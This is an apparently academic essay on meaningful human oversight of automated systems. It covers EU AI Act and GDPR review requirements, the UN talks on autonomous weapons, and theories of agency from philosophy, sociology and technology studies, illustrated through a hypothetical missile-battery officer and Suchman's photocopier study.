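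The fourth paragraph is the most detailed. The people overseeing the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- (b) remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
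- (e) intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

If the Act applied to the missile battery, the officer's veto would do much to satisfy (d) and (e). It would not help with (a) or (c) if she could see only a label. Her training to trust the label would count against the battery under (b). Better training might still not be enough, since knowing about a bias doesn't by itself remove it.

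Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a system could satisfy every clause even if its overseer approves everything. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring customers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have or how many cases she may handle in a day.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

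The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and the Commission proposed the delay partly because these were not ready. The Working Party's 2018 guidelines, though they concern a different law, are still the most useful source on what counts as real human review.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been trying to write a comparable rule for weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The version it took into its 2026 sessions, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it:

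- A human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible for using the weapon limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

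None of these measures requires a person to approve each shot. A commander takes most of them beforehand, which fits Wood's view that the limits people set in advance matter more than having a person press the button. Other parts of the draft covered the operator, with provisions on training, understandable interfaces and automation bias.

States argued for months over whether those people also need a weapon whose behaviour they can foresee and explain. An earlier draft had called for the weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the new version had dropped this requirement. July's draft report restored it, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it essential in its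 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The final report, which the group adopted in September, omits it again. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

This was a serious loss because limits on area and time don't by themselves give a commander real control. If he limits a weapon to ten square kilometres and six hours but can't foresee what it will fire at within those limits, he has limited only how large a mistake could be.

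The final report still treats human control and judgment as necessary for complying with international law, but states interpret this differently. On the last day, Türkiye said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. A few days later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

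On that last day, the group's chair also explained that whether the report covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A battery that can fire automatically at anything it classes as a missile would therefore seem to be covered, even while it is set to wait for someone to press a "confirm" key.

At the review conference in November 2026, states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not turn the report into law. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

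### A person's capacity or a working practice

The tests overlap considerably, even though they come from privacy law, product regulation and arms control. The Working Party and the AI Act both require authority and competence. Information also comes up repeatedly, as "all the relevant data", an output the overseer can interpret or an understandable interface. Time gets surprisingly little attention, even though nobody can consider all the relevant data in ten seconds. The weapons draft would require that people be able to deactivate a weapon in a timely manner, but the other tests mostly leave time implicit.

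The remaining criterion, which Article 14 does not include, is whether the reviewer ever overrides the machine. It comes from the regulators' remark about employees who routinely apply an output, and from cases in which judges considered what lenders usually did with a low score.

A person's authority, competence, information and time seem to be facts about that individual. Together they resemble Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, because they help to establish whether the person would respond to a good reason to decide differently from the machine. Whether people ever do decide differently is a fact about how an office works, and establishing it requires evidence from many cases and several people.

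But a person's capacity to review decisions also depends on how the work is organized. If a careful loan officer moves to a branch that expects 400 decisions a day, she loses the ability to review them, even though she hasn't changed. Her time depends on staffing and targets, and her authority depends partly on what happened to the last colleague who overruled the score. So although the texts mostly describe a person's capacity, the evidence for or against it is largely about working practice.

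One can reply that capacity is what counts and that practice is only evidence of it. That fits the Uber case reasonably well, since the judges asked whether particular reviews were genuine. It fits SCHUFA less well, because the lenders' habit of following the score was enough to make the score itself the decision, without any finding about what a particular clerk could have done.

Under this approach, an investigator looking into the case of the officer at the battery would check her unit's records as well as her own. If the software had mislabelled aircraft before and nobody had vetoed a launch, the investigator would find it hard to believe that the veto was a working safeguard. If other officers had vetoed launches and kept their jobs, the investigator should look more closely at how she used her 15 seconds.

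### Cost, and compliance on paper

Businesses can object that these tests defeat the purpose of automation. A lender buys a scoring program to avoid paying someone to read every file. If the law makes the lender employ readers anyway, it will look for cheap ones. It can satisfy most of the criteria with documents, such as a training certificate, a job description that mentions authority and a log with a name beside each decision. It can also require staff to overrule the program in two per cent of cases, which they could do at random.

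The GDPR doesn't require a person to review every file, which weakens the complaint about cost. A lender that can rely on a contract or on consent may let the program decide, as long as a human will properly reconsider the case of anyone who objects. This costs far less than reviewing everyone, and it directs attention to people who have something to add. However, it depends on applicants knowing that they can object, and many won't know this.

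Organisations may comply only on paper, but the Uber case shows that requiring two reviewers to agree is not enough to convince a court. Planted test cases are also harder to fake than a log. Airport security software sometimes projects an image of a weapon onto the X-ray of an ordinary bag to see whether the screener notices. A bank could likewise plant loan files that contain an obvious error, and an army could plant simulated tracks. A reviewer who approves everything would fail, as would one who overrules the program at random to fill a quota. The organisation would still be testing itself, so a regulator would need to choose some of the planted cases and see all the results.

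## Practice-based accounts in philosophy and social theory

Practice-based accounts hold that being an agent is a skill people learn from others and a standing they have among them, and that it is a mistake to begin an investigation of agency by looking for an inner state. The EU's judges took a similar approach in the German credit-score case, which they decided by what lenders usually did rather than by what any clerk had been thinking.

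A recruit on her first day at a console can press every key an experienced officer can, but it would be odd to say that she can veto a launch. She doesn't know what would be a good reason for a veto, nobody expects one from her, and if she pressed the veto key, the crew would assume she had done it by mistake.

Philosophers have written mainly about the standing that she lacks, and social theorists mainly about the skill.

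### Saying that someone did it

In 1949 the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people use sentences such as "he did it" mainly to ascribe responsibility, much as a judge does in giving a verdict. He thought philosophers had misunderstood these sentences by taking them to describe an event.

In Hart's main example, people see a man hit a woman and say "he hit her". They then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to attack him, that a bully forced him to do it, or that he is mad. Hart claimed that they would now refuse to say "he did it", at least without qualification. Yet what they saw has not changed, so he concluded that the original remark can't merely have described it.

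Hart based his account of action on a pattern he found in the law. A student may learn all the conditions for a valid contract, such as an offer and an acceptance, but she doesn't understand contracts until she also learns what can follow the word "unless". Fraud, for example, can defeat a contract that meets every condition. Hart called such concepts defeasible and thought action was one of them. If he was right, no list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define action, and there is no point in searching for a mental ingredient that turns a movement into an action.

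Peter Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, objected that people do hundreds of things on purpose that nobody would think of blaming or excusing. He also described a community that punished even accidental killing with death. When a man fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck, the victim's brother demanded the man's life. The chief told the brother to climb the tree and fall on the culprit in the same way, but he declined. The brother still held the man responsible, but he clearly knew the difference between falling on someone and doing it on purpose, so judging that someone is responsible must be separate from judging that he acted on purpose.

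Geach's most influential objection is about "if" clauses. Someone who says "If he hit her, his hand will be sore" isn't accusing anyone. But "he hit her" must mean the same there as it does in an accusation, or nobody could combine the accusation with the conditional to infer that his hand will be sore. So its meaning can't consist in ascribing responsibility. Geach thought that ascribing an act to someone is making a causal statement about the act, though he admitted he had no adequate account of the kind of causation involved.

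Hart left the essay out of his 1968 collection, citing this critique among others, and in a 1988 interview he called the essay's main claim a mistake. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, thinks Hart conceded for the wrong reason. On this reading, Hart's argument rested on defeasibility, and his remarks about what speakers do with "he did it" contributed almost nothing to it, so an objection to those remarks does not refute the argument. Duarte d'Almeida does not try to show that Hart was right about action. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, goes further and holds that even the link between ascribing acts and responsibility is less mistaken than some critics have supposed.

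The argument from defeasibility also has a gap. Someone who says "he hit her" usually means more than that his fist struck her face, and may withdraw the statement simply because the rest of what they meant turned out to be false. Hart's excuses also differ from one another. A man who hits a woman in self-defence still hits her on purpose, even if nobody should blame him.

Practice-based accounts still hold as descriptions of procedure. If the console log reads "launch confirmed", an inquiry will treat the launch as the officer's act unless someone gives a reason not to. The inquiry's customs determine which reasons it will consider and who has to provide them. For example, whether "I was trained to trust the label" counts as a reason may vary between armies.

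### Resentment and the pleas that suspend it

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson explained why accidents and madness, which Hart had listed together as excuses, should be treated separately. He started from people's feelings about how others treat them. If someone treads on a person's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent it much less. People care a great deal about whether others show them goodwill or ill will. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. These attitudes express a demand for some degree of regard. People feel indignant because they also make this demand on behalf of others, and guilty because they accept that it applies to them.

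Pleas such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" imply that the injury showed no ill will, but leave the person who caused it a fully responsible agent. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child" or "That's purely compulsive behaviour", present him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson called seeing a person this way the objective attitude. Someone who takes this attitude can talk and even negotiate with the person, but can only pretend to reason or quarrel with him.

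Strawson used this distinction to answer the worry about determinism. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone acts in ignorance, and it can't be true that everyone is abnormal. People sometimes suspend their reactive attitudes towards someone because he can't take part in ordinary relationships. They can also do so temporarily with a normal adult, for instance to escape the strains of involvement. Strawson argued that they don't do it in either case because they have concluded that determinism is true of the person's behaviour. He found it practically inconceivable that a theory could make people give up these attitudes altogether. He added that if people could choose, they should consider what human life would gain or lose, and that determinism would have no bearing on this.

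*Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common readings of this argument. On the first, people are psychologically incapable of giving up the attitudes. On the second, nobody can support or challenge a whole practice using notions that the practice itself constitutes, just as nobody can ask whether chess as a whole is a legal move. According to the book, neither reading prepares one for what the lecture actually says. The second reading is more useful here because it makes being responsible a position within a practice.

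Strawson's remarks on children also suggest, though he doesn't quite say so, that they become responsible partly because adults treat them as if they already were. Parents manage a small child, but they also thank her and tell her off as if she were already answerable for what she does. Strawson wrote that such "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances."

McGeer (2014) emphasises these everyday practices of holding people responsible and reads Strawson as a consequentialist, someone who justifies a practice by its effects. This is surprising because Strawson attacked philosophers who defended blame only as a way of regulating behaviour, though he accepted that blame has this effect and that the effect matters.

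Armies take both attitudes to their soldiers. They drill them as if they were equipment, but court-martial them as responsible adults. If the officer at the battery says that she had no way to check the label, she is pleading ignorance and remains a full member of the profession. She could instead say that her instructors drilled her until she could do nothing else, but then she would be asking others to see her as a faulty component. Many officers would refuse to make that plea even if it cleared them.

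Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, applies this kind of view to machines. She draws on Strawson and on the philosophers Stephen Darwall and Robert Brandom, who hold that responsible people make demands on one another and answer them with reasons. An autonomous system can't do this, she argues, so it can't be responsible in the way a person is, however capable it becomes. Current software can produce reasons and apologies on request, so the argument has to rest on more than the ability to reply. For Brandom, giving a reason also commits the speaker, and others can then hold her to that commitment. It is unclear what holding a machine to a commitment would involve.

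### Choice as a status

In *Understanding Agency*, the British sociologist Barry Barnes (1999) turned ideas of this kind into a sociology of free will. He argued that when people say someone chose to do something, they are granting her a status, although they seem to be reporting an inner power. Someone with this status is accountable, in that others may ask her why she did it and expect an answer. She is also susceptible, in that their approval and disapproval affect what she does next. People can coordinate their actions because they are accountable and susceptible to one another.

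On this view, calling an action chosen roughly marks it as one that talking to the person might change. It doesn't imply that the action had no causes. A word from the librarian is likely to stop a man from shouting in a library but not from sneezing, so only the shouting counts as chosen.

This explains why people argue so hard over the word "chose". A manager who says a worker chose to skip a safety check may be right, but he is also holding the worker responsible, when a different description would have drawn attention to the rota.

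Choice can't consist only of status, however. Slave-owners often denied enslaved people any standing to decide things for themselves, yet enslaved people planned escapes and carried them out. Barnes could reply that enslaved people granted the status to one another. No doubt they did, but only because they could already plan, ask each other for reasons and act on the answers.

### Structures, habits and practices

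Social theorists came to the subject through a dispute about how far social structures, such as class, law and language, determine what people do. *Free will, determinism and the “problem” of structure and agency* quotes a description of this dispute as "the central problem in social and political theory". It also quotes Émile Durkheim, who thought sociology could look for social causes without taking a side on free will.

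Anthony Giddens tried to end the dispute in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He defined agency by people's power to make a difference, including the power to refrain from acting, rather than by their intentions. For him, someone is the agent of an event if she could have acted differently at some point and the event would not have happened without her intervention. He discussed a version of the Bismarck example, in which a submarine officer pulls the wrong lever, and rejected the view that an act must be intentional under some description to count as agency.

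People exercise this power through structures, which Giddens defined as rules and resources. Someone who speaks a correct English sentence relies on English grammar and unintentionally helps keep it in use. Similarly, each officer who lets a countdown run relies on her unit's way of doing things and makes it a little more normal for the next officer. Giddens added that people can't put into words much of what they know about how to carry on, so interviewing them is not enough.

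Pierre Bourdieu called this sort of knowledge *habitus*, meaning the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their living conditions and bring to new situations. Among the Kabyle of Algeria, where he did fieldwork, a man insults the giver if he reciprocates a gift immediately and looks ungrateful if he waits too long. No rule specifies the right interval, but a competent man senses it, as a tennis player moves to where the ball will land without calculating. Habitus therefore allows much more improvisation than a drill, but within limits that people rarely notice, because they don't seriously consider doing what "people like us" never do.

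Dispositions can also outlast the conditions that formed them. If the officer had learned her job at a base where every fast, low track was hostile, and then moved to one that shared its airspace with an ally, her intuitive reading of the screen would be out of date, and she would see nothing on the screen to indicate this.

The American philosopher Theodore Schatzki gave one of the most systematic accounts of practices. In *The Site of the Social* (2002), he described a practice as a set of doings and sayings that people organise through shared understandings, explicit rules, and accepted ends with the emotions that go with them. In a missile crew, the understandings would include how to tell a real alarm from a test, and the rules would include the written rules of engagement. The main end would be to protect the base, and the emotions would include the dread of being the person who let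 a missile through. Manuals don't mention that dread, so an investigator could easily miss it.

Schatzki also distinguished whether an action makes sense to the person doing it from whether it is rational or right. Letting the countdown run may have made complete sense to the officer during the alarm. That would help explain what she did without justifying it.

These theories are better at explaining why people carry on as before than why they sometimes stop. Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische tried to correct this in "What Is Agency?" (1998). They divided agency into habit, imagining possible futures, and judging what the present situation calls for. Every action involves all three, but in different proportions. A commander planning next month's deployment has to imagine a good deal. An officer with 15 seconds to decide relies mostly on habit, but if her instructors regularly had crews picture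 a red track as an airliner full of passengers, that possibility might occur to her in time.

In 2001 the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn defined agency, in deliberately minimal terms, as "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act". The definition leaves open whether an agent has to be an individual, or even human. She also warned against treating agency as a synonym for resistance, so on her definition an officer who follows the drill may exercise as much agency as one who defies it. The difficulty is that "mediated" can mean several things.

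### Three claims about practice

Writers on practice often run together three claims:

- Practices shape a capacity to act that people would have anyway.
- People cannot have this capacity without practices.
- Agency is nothing beyond practices.

Ahearn's definition fits either of the first two. Silvia Gherardi (2025), in *What is the Place of the Human Being in Practice Theories?*, comes closest to the third. She studies organisations and borrows from actor-network theory, which counts objects among the participants in an action. She argues that the human being is "not pre-given" but arises in relation to practices, and that agency is distributed between humans and nonhumans. She recommends studying the practice rather than the practitioner.

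Critics charge that practice-based accounts lose sight of the individual and leave no basis for criticising a bad practice. The British sociologist Margaret Archer raised an objection to Giddens that bears on both charges. She argued that if agency and structure are two sides of the same thing, nobody can examine how one affects the other. She wanted to separate them in time. On her account, structures exist before the people who act within them, and persist or change after those people act.

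One of Archer's examples is a national literacy campaign. If most adults are illiterate when it starts, progress will be slow however determined the government is, because few people can teach. The people running the campaign did not cause the illiteracy, although they may end it. Giddens could reply that he also recommended studying institutions and individual conduct separately. But he meant this as a convenience for the researcher, whereas Archer thought that structures and people really have different powers.

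The claim that practices only shape an existing capacity avoids both charges, because people keep an ability to act and judge that doesn't come from the practice, and they can use it to criticise the practice. But this claim adds little to the intention-based account, since Davidson could accept that training helps cause an officer's beliefs and desires.

Only some actions depend on practices. A baby can reach for a rattle without joining any organised activity, and Archer argued that people develop a sense of self partly by handling physical things, independently of society. But nobody can checkmate an opponent, get married or veto a launch unless the relevant practice exists. The claim that people need practices to be able to act is therefore too strong for agency in general, but correct for most of the actions an inquiry is likely to examine.

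Practice-based accounts still leave room for the individual. A child needs other people to learn English, but she then says things that none of them has said. These accounts also allow for criticism, because people who learn a practice learn its standards and can use them to criticize what their colleagues do. For example, an officer whose doctrine requires her to identify a target can point out that 15 seconds is not long enough to do it.

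That reply fails if the standards themselves are bad. Strawson held that people can criticise particular attitudes from within the general framework but can't justify the framework as a whole. That limit applies to a framework he thought any human society has, not to the customs of one missile crew. The crew's members are also parents, citizens and former members of other units, and they can criticise the crew by standards they learned elsewhere.

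Both charges seriously weaken the claim that agency is nothing beyond practices. Suppose two officers took the same course and served in the same crew, but one vetoes a launch that the other would have let through. If agency is only practice, some other practice must explain the difference. Perhaps one of them used to be an air traffic controller. Such an explanation is worth looking for and will often exist, but insisting that there must always be one assumes what needs proving.

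Gherardi answers that "decentring the human subject does not mean removing it". Piiroinen (2023) argues that theories which merge agency and structure conflict with free and capable agency only under a very demanding idea of freedom, the kind incompatibilists find intuitive. The political theorist Sharon Krause holds that agency is socially and materially distributed but still often robust, and that it remains a source of accountable activity. These replies are reasonable, but they seem to defend a person who has her own abilities, which other people helped to form and help to sustain. That requires only the more modest claim that people need practices to have those abilities.

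Gherardi wants research to be emancipatory, and she suggests asking how people could assemble a working practice differently. But an army could also reassemble a crew so that it shoots sooner and asks fewer questions, so she needs a standard for calling one arrangement better than another. Her openly stated feminist and ethical commitments supply one, though they don't follow from the claim that agency arises in practice.

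### What the officer's unit had made normal

An investigator who accepts a practice-based account will begin with what officers in that unit normally did when the software labelled a track as a missile. Perhaps "monitoring" there meant letting the countdown run. Instructors may have marked trainees down for hesitating in the simulator, doctrine may have described the veto as a remedy for equipment faults, and the crew may never have seen anyone use it. If so, the officer did her job competently by the standards she had learned, and almost anyone with her training would have done the same. Although she had a veto key, her unit had left her little more able to use it than the recruit was on her first day.

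The investigator should also find out which response an officer had to explain. Suppose a veto led to a week of interviews and letting the battery fire led to none. In Barnes's terms, only a veto led the unit to grant her the status of someone who chooses. After the accident, her superiors may call her inaction a choice too, although nobody treated it as one before.

If officers press "confirm" as routinely as they would otherwise let the countdown run, the two versions of the case are nearly the same practice. The practice would be different if the crew expected an officer to say aloud what she thought the track was, and why, before pressing the key. Pressing it would then be something she could do well or badly, and her colleagues could challenge her.

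To find this out, the investigator has to watch ordinary shifts and drills and compare them with the manual. Recent arrivals are especially worth interviewing because they still notice things that veterans take for granted. Following Archer's advice about time, the investigator should also establish what was already in place when the officer joined the unit, what she did there, and what the unit changed after the accident.

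## Technology studies: agency spread across people and machines

Suppose the army replaces the officer's console but keeps her crew, its drills and its doctrine the same. The old screen showed "missile", and the new one shows "missile, 60% certain". Some officers who would have let the countdown run with the old screen would probably veto the launch with the new one. Someone who studied only the unit's customs couldn't explain the difference, because only the console changed.

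From about 1980, sociologists and anthropologists who did fieldwork in laboratories and offices began to object to a common picture of technology, in which a person has a purpose and uses a tool to carry it out. Equipment can change what people do even when it works exactly as its makers intended. The French sociologist Bruno Latour gave the example of a speed bump. Even a driver who doesn't care about the children at a school slows down to protect her suspension, so the bump does a job that would otherwise need a police officer. Machines also do things that even their builders did not intend. The sociologist Pickering (1993) wrote in *The Mangle of Practice* that human agents "conspicuously do not call all the shots" in science and technology.

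### Two people and a photocopier

In the early 1980s, Xerox heard that customers found one of its photocopiers "too complicated", which puzzled the designers. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use it for the first time. They were clearly confused, but so was she, and she decided she had to film them.

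In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 Xerox report that became a book in 1987, Suchman studied the same copier with an "expert help system" attached. As Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading*, the idea was that if users could not understand the machine, engineers could design it to understand them.

The system first prompted the user to describe the originals and the copies they wanted. It used the answers to select a plan, which it displayed as instructions, one step at a time. It could detect the user's on-screen choices and certain changes to the copier, such as an opened cover or a loaded tray. After each change, it worked backwards from the last step of the plan to find what the user still had to do.

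Suchman gave first-time users jobs that had caused trouble in offices, and left them alone with the copier while a camera ran. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people doing a job together have to tell each other what they think is going on. She then set out each transcript in four columns:

1. what the users said and did that the machine could not register
2. what they did that it could register
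3. what the machine then did that they could see
4. the designers' reason for that response

In one session, two users wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could make these only from loose sheets, so they first had to copy the journal on the glass to make a loose master. When they found that the pages were larger than standard paper, they started again with the reduction feature. This time the system skipped the early instructions and went straight to "Press the Start button" because the cover was closed, which the designers had taken as a sign that the user was ready to start. The system appeared to take into account that they had already placed the journal, although it had no record of what they had done and could not detect whether anything was on the glass.

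Later the same users had their master copy, but the two-sided copies came out in the wrong order, so they tried again. They expected the system to skip ahead as before, once it "realizes that we've done all that", as one of them put it. Instead, the screen showed instructions for copying a bound document, because that was how they had described the job. They waited, re-entered the job, and tried to fool the system by opening and closing part of the copier. Suchman notes that this would have worked with a different cover. In the end they changed their answer about whether the document was bound from yes to no.

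Anyone watching the video could tell what the two users were trying to do, because they talked, pointed and read aloud. The machine could detect none of this. Suchman compared its access to their behaviour to looking through a keyhole. This limited access also made mistakes hard to catch, because each new display implied that the users had done everything right so far, although the system had checked only what its sensors covered.

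Suchman chose beginners because they struggle visibly with things that practised users do without apparent effort. She wasn't trying to measure how often people failed. A current system with a microphone might have detected that the users had finished with the journal, but it would still have to infer what they wanted from what it detected. Its designers would still have to decide what to treat as a sign that someone was ready or had agreed.

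### Plans as maps

The plan determined what the system displayed but not what the users did. They had to work out what each instruction meant for the objects in front of them. When the screen displayed an instruction to centre the journal over the "registration guide", one of them guessed that the guide was "this line thingy here".

Suchman concluded that researchers in artificial intelligence were wrong to treat a plan as a model of the action itself. She compared a plan to a map, which leaves out most of the terrain and is useful because the traveller can look at the terrain too. She wrote that plans no more control actions than a map controls a traveller's movements (quoted in *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, a Norwegian teaching note by Svein, 2023). She also used Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list, which specifies what he should bring home but not which aisle to try first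 or how to choose between brands. For Suchman, plans are resources that people use to think ahead, check their progress and explain afterwards what they did, rather than the cause of each thing they do.

Suchman's view is close to Bratman's in that he also thought of plans as partial. But Bratman thought that a woman's settled intention to fly to Oslo helps get her to the airport. Suchman thought that saying someone acted on a plan only repeats that she acted purposefully, without explaining how she managed it. Her recordings support her about the details, but they don't show that plans cause nothing. The two users kept trying to make two-sided copies despite repeated failures, and their persistence is hard to explain without mentioning what they had set out to do.

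People can also find more meaning in a machine's output than anyone put there. Suchman cites an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more since the first answer or had some deeper reason.

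### A man with a gun and a crew with a chart

Latour and his colleague Michel Callon developed actor-network theory, which studies how people and things become linked so that they get something done together. They called any participant an "actant". Bode quotes a definition of the term: "whoever or whatever takes part in the process".

Latour's best-known example comes from the American argument over gun control. One side holds that guns kill people, and the other that people kill people. Latour thought both sides wrongly assumed that the person and the gun stay the same when they come together. A man angry enough to hit someone may want to kill that person once he is holding a pistol. The pistol also changes, from an object in a drawer to a weapon with a target. Latour therefore attributed the shooting to the combination of man and gun, which can do what neither could do alone.

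The example makes it hard to call the gun neutral, but it doesn't show that the gun has aims of its own. Davidson could correctly say that the gun gave the man a new option and that he formed a new intention. But an investigator who asked only about his intention might not notice that he would never have formed it without the gun.

The American anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, the crew had to establish the ship's position every few minutes. A sailor on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. A third sailor wrote the bearings down, and a fourth drew them as lines on the chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. If the lines formed a large triangle instead of meeting at a point, there was an error.

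To work out the ship's position, the crew drew lines on a chart instead of doing trigonometry, and kept earlier bearings in a logbook so that nobody had to remember them. Hutchins concluded that thinking was spread over the crew and its instruments, and that the group as a whole had cognitive abilities different from those of any member. Once, when the ship lost power while entering harbour and its gyrocompass failed, the sailors had to correct each bearing by arithmetic. They did this haphazardly at first, but over the next few dozen bearings they settled into an efficient way of dividing up the arithmetic, which none of them had planned.

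Hutchins's study suggests that a group can get a wrong answer even when each member does their job properly, for example because the chart is out of date. But it doesn't establish that the chart was an agent, because Hutchins was explaining how a group gets an answer.

### Resistance and accommodation

Unlike navigators, scientists who build a new instrument often don't know even roughly what it will do. Pickering's main case is the bubble chamber, a device for detecting subatomic particles. In the early 1950s, physicists looked for "strange" particles using cloud chambers, tanks of vapour in which a passing particle leaves a trail of droplets, but they rarely found any. Donald Glaser, a physicist at the University of Michigan, reasoned that a denser filling would give the particles more to hit. He tried various liquids and solids without seeing any tracks, then succeeded in 1952 with a small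 chamber of superheated liquid, in which particles left trails of bubbles.

Glaser wanted to use his chamber on cosmic rays, partly to avoid joining one of the large teams that worked at particle accelerators. Cosmic rays arrive unpredictably, so he connected the chamber to a detector that would set it off when one came through. He got no tracks with any arrangement he tried, and concluded that the tracks vanished before the chamber could expand. He gave up on cosmic rays and moved to accelerators, where particles arrive at known times. There he built a larger chamber filled with xenon, and again saw no tracks until colleagues suggested adding ethylene. This success also led physicists to replace the theory of bubble formation that Glaser had relied on.

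Pickering calls each obstacle to a goal a resistance, and whatever the person does to get round it an accommodation. Glaser changed his machine, his theory, his goal and the way he worked. He had invented the chamber with one graduate student and $2,000 from his university, but the xenon project needed about $25,000 for salaries and as much again for equipment. Pickering named the process after the mangle, an old device for squeezing water out of washing, because it changes both the people and the machines.

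The absence of tracks in the chamber was a resistance only because Glaser wanted tracks. Pickering therefore held that resistances depend on both what people want and what things do. He also held that nobody could have known in advance what the chamber would do or what Glaser would end up wanting.

The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad went further, Suchman explains in *Agencies in Technology Design*, by arguing that the relation between people and things comes before their separation. A particular way of observing then makes a "cut" between the observer and what she observes. Barad drew on the physicist Niels Bohr's example of someone feeling her way round a dark room with a stick. If she grips it firmly, the stick is part of what she feels the floor with, but if she holds it loosely, she feels the stick itself. Barad concludes that agency is "not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings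 of the world".

What Bohr says about the stick is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply that relations come before the things they relate. Someone can doubt that claim and still agree that what a person can do depends on what she is holding and how she holds it.

### Do humans and things count alike?

In their analyses, Latour and Callon described people and things in the same terms to avoid deciding in advance which participants mattered. Pickering adopted much of their approach but kept human intention in his account. People have goals for the future, and he saw no reason to think that televisions or DNA molecules do. He also noticed that some of Latour's explanations, in which people win others over by appealing to their interests, make sense only for beings with intentions.

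Suchman also distinguished people from machines, but on different grounds. In the photocopier study, the users could look around, ask each other questions and notice that something had gone wrong, while the machine had only its plan and its sensors. In her later work, she held that people and machines can act only within arrangements that include both. An article by Suchman and Thimm (2024) is titled *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans*. Suchman cites Dawn Goodwin's study of patients under anaesthetic. As a patient loses consciousness, machines and staff gradually take over the work of keeping her alive, and they hand it back as she wakes.

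Suchman argued that people remain accountable even when agency is spread across people and machines. Following Barad, she held that where people draw the boundary between human and machine has real consequences, and that they must answer for how they draw it. She thought this required them to understand what an arrangement of people and machines does and to keep working on it, and that finding a single author would not be enough.

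The British sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected in 1992 to treating humans and things alike. As Pickering reports their argument, a sociologist who wants to include the actions of things in her account has two options. She can study what scientists say about things, but then she is really studying people. Or she can try to say what the things did, but then she has to take the scientists' word for it, since they have the instruments and training.

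Callon and Latour replied that these were not the only options. They borrowed from semiotics, the study of signs, in which a character in a text may be a person or an object and may change from one to the other. They proposed to follow participants in the same way, without first sorting them into real things and human constructions. Pickering called this clever but thought it was a retreat, because their approach had been attractive for dealing with what machines do and not only with texts. His own answer was that Glaser himself didn't know what his chamber would do while he was building it, so a sociologist who follows the work as it happens does not have to defer to him.

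That answer is less useful to an accident investigator, because the manufacturer's engineers already have an explanation when she arrives, and perhaps a reason to prefer it. She needs their logs and their help to find out what the software contributed, so she depends on them in the way Collins and Yearley described. She can reduce that dependence by hiring other engineers to rerun the recorded data. Collins and Yearley's objection is a good reason to do so, but it doesn't show that the software contributed nothing.

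### A spectrum, and how to measure it

Bode applied these ideas to military software in 2025. She criticises the common practice of dividing work according to lists of what people and machines each do best. Giving part of a job to a machine can create new weaknesses, such as lapses of attention in the person left to watch it. People who rely on such lists overlook this because they assume that people and machines keep the same strengths and weaknesses when they work together.

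Bode proposes a spectrum from human agency to machine agency, on which she places each practice where people and machines interact. Some practices leave more room for human abilities, such as judging by context, while others favour the machine's way of processing data, which she associates with an inability to say "I don't know". Short deadlines, too much data and automation bias push a practice towards the machine end. She suggests that armies map their practices on the spectrum and watch which way they move, but she doesn't provide a scale.

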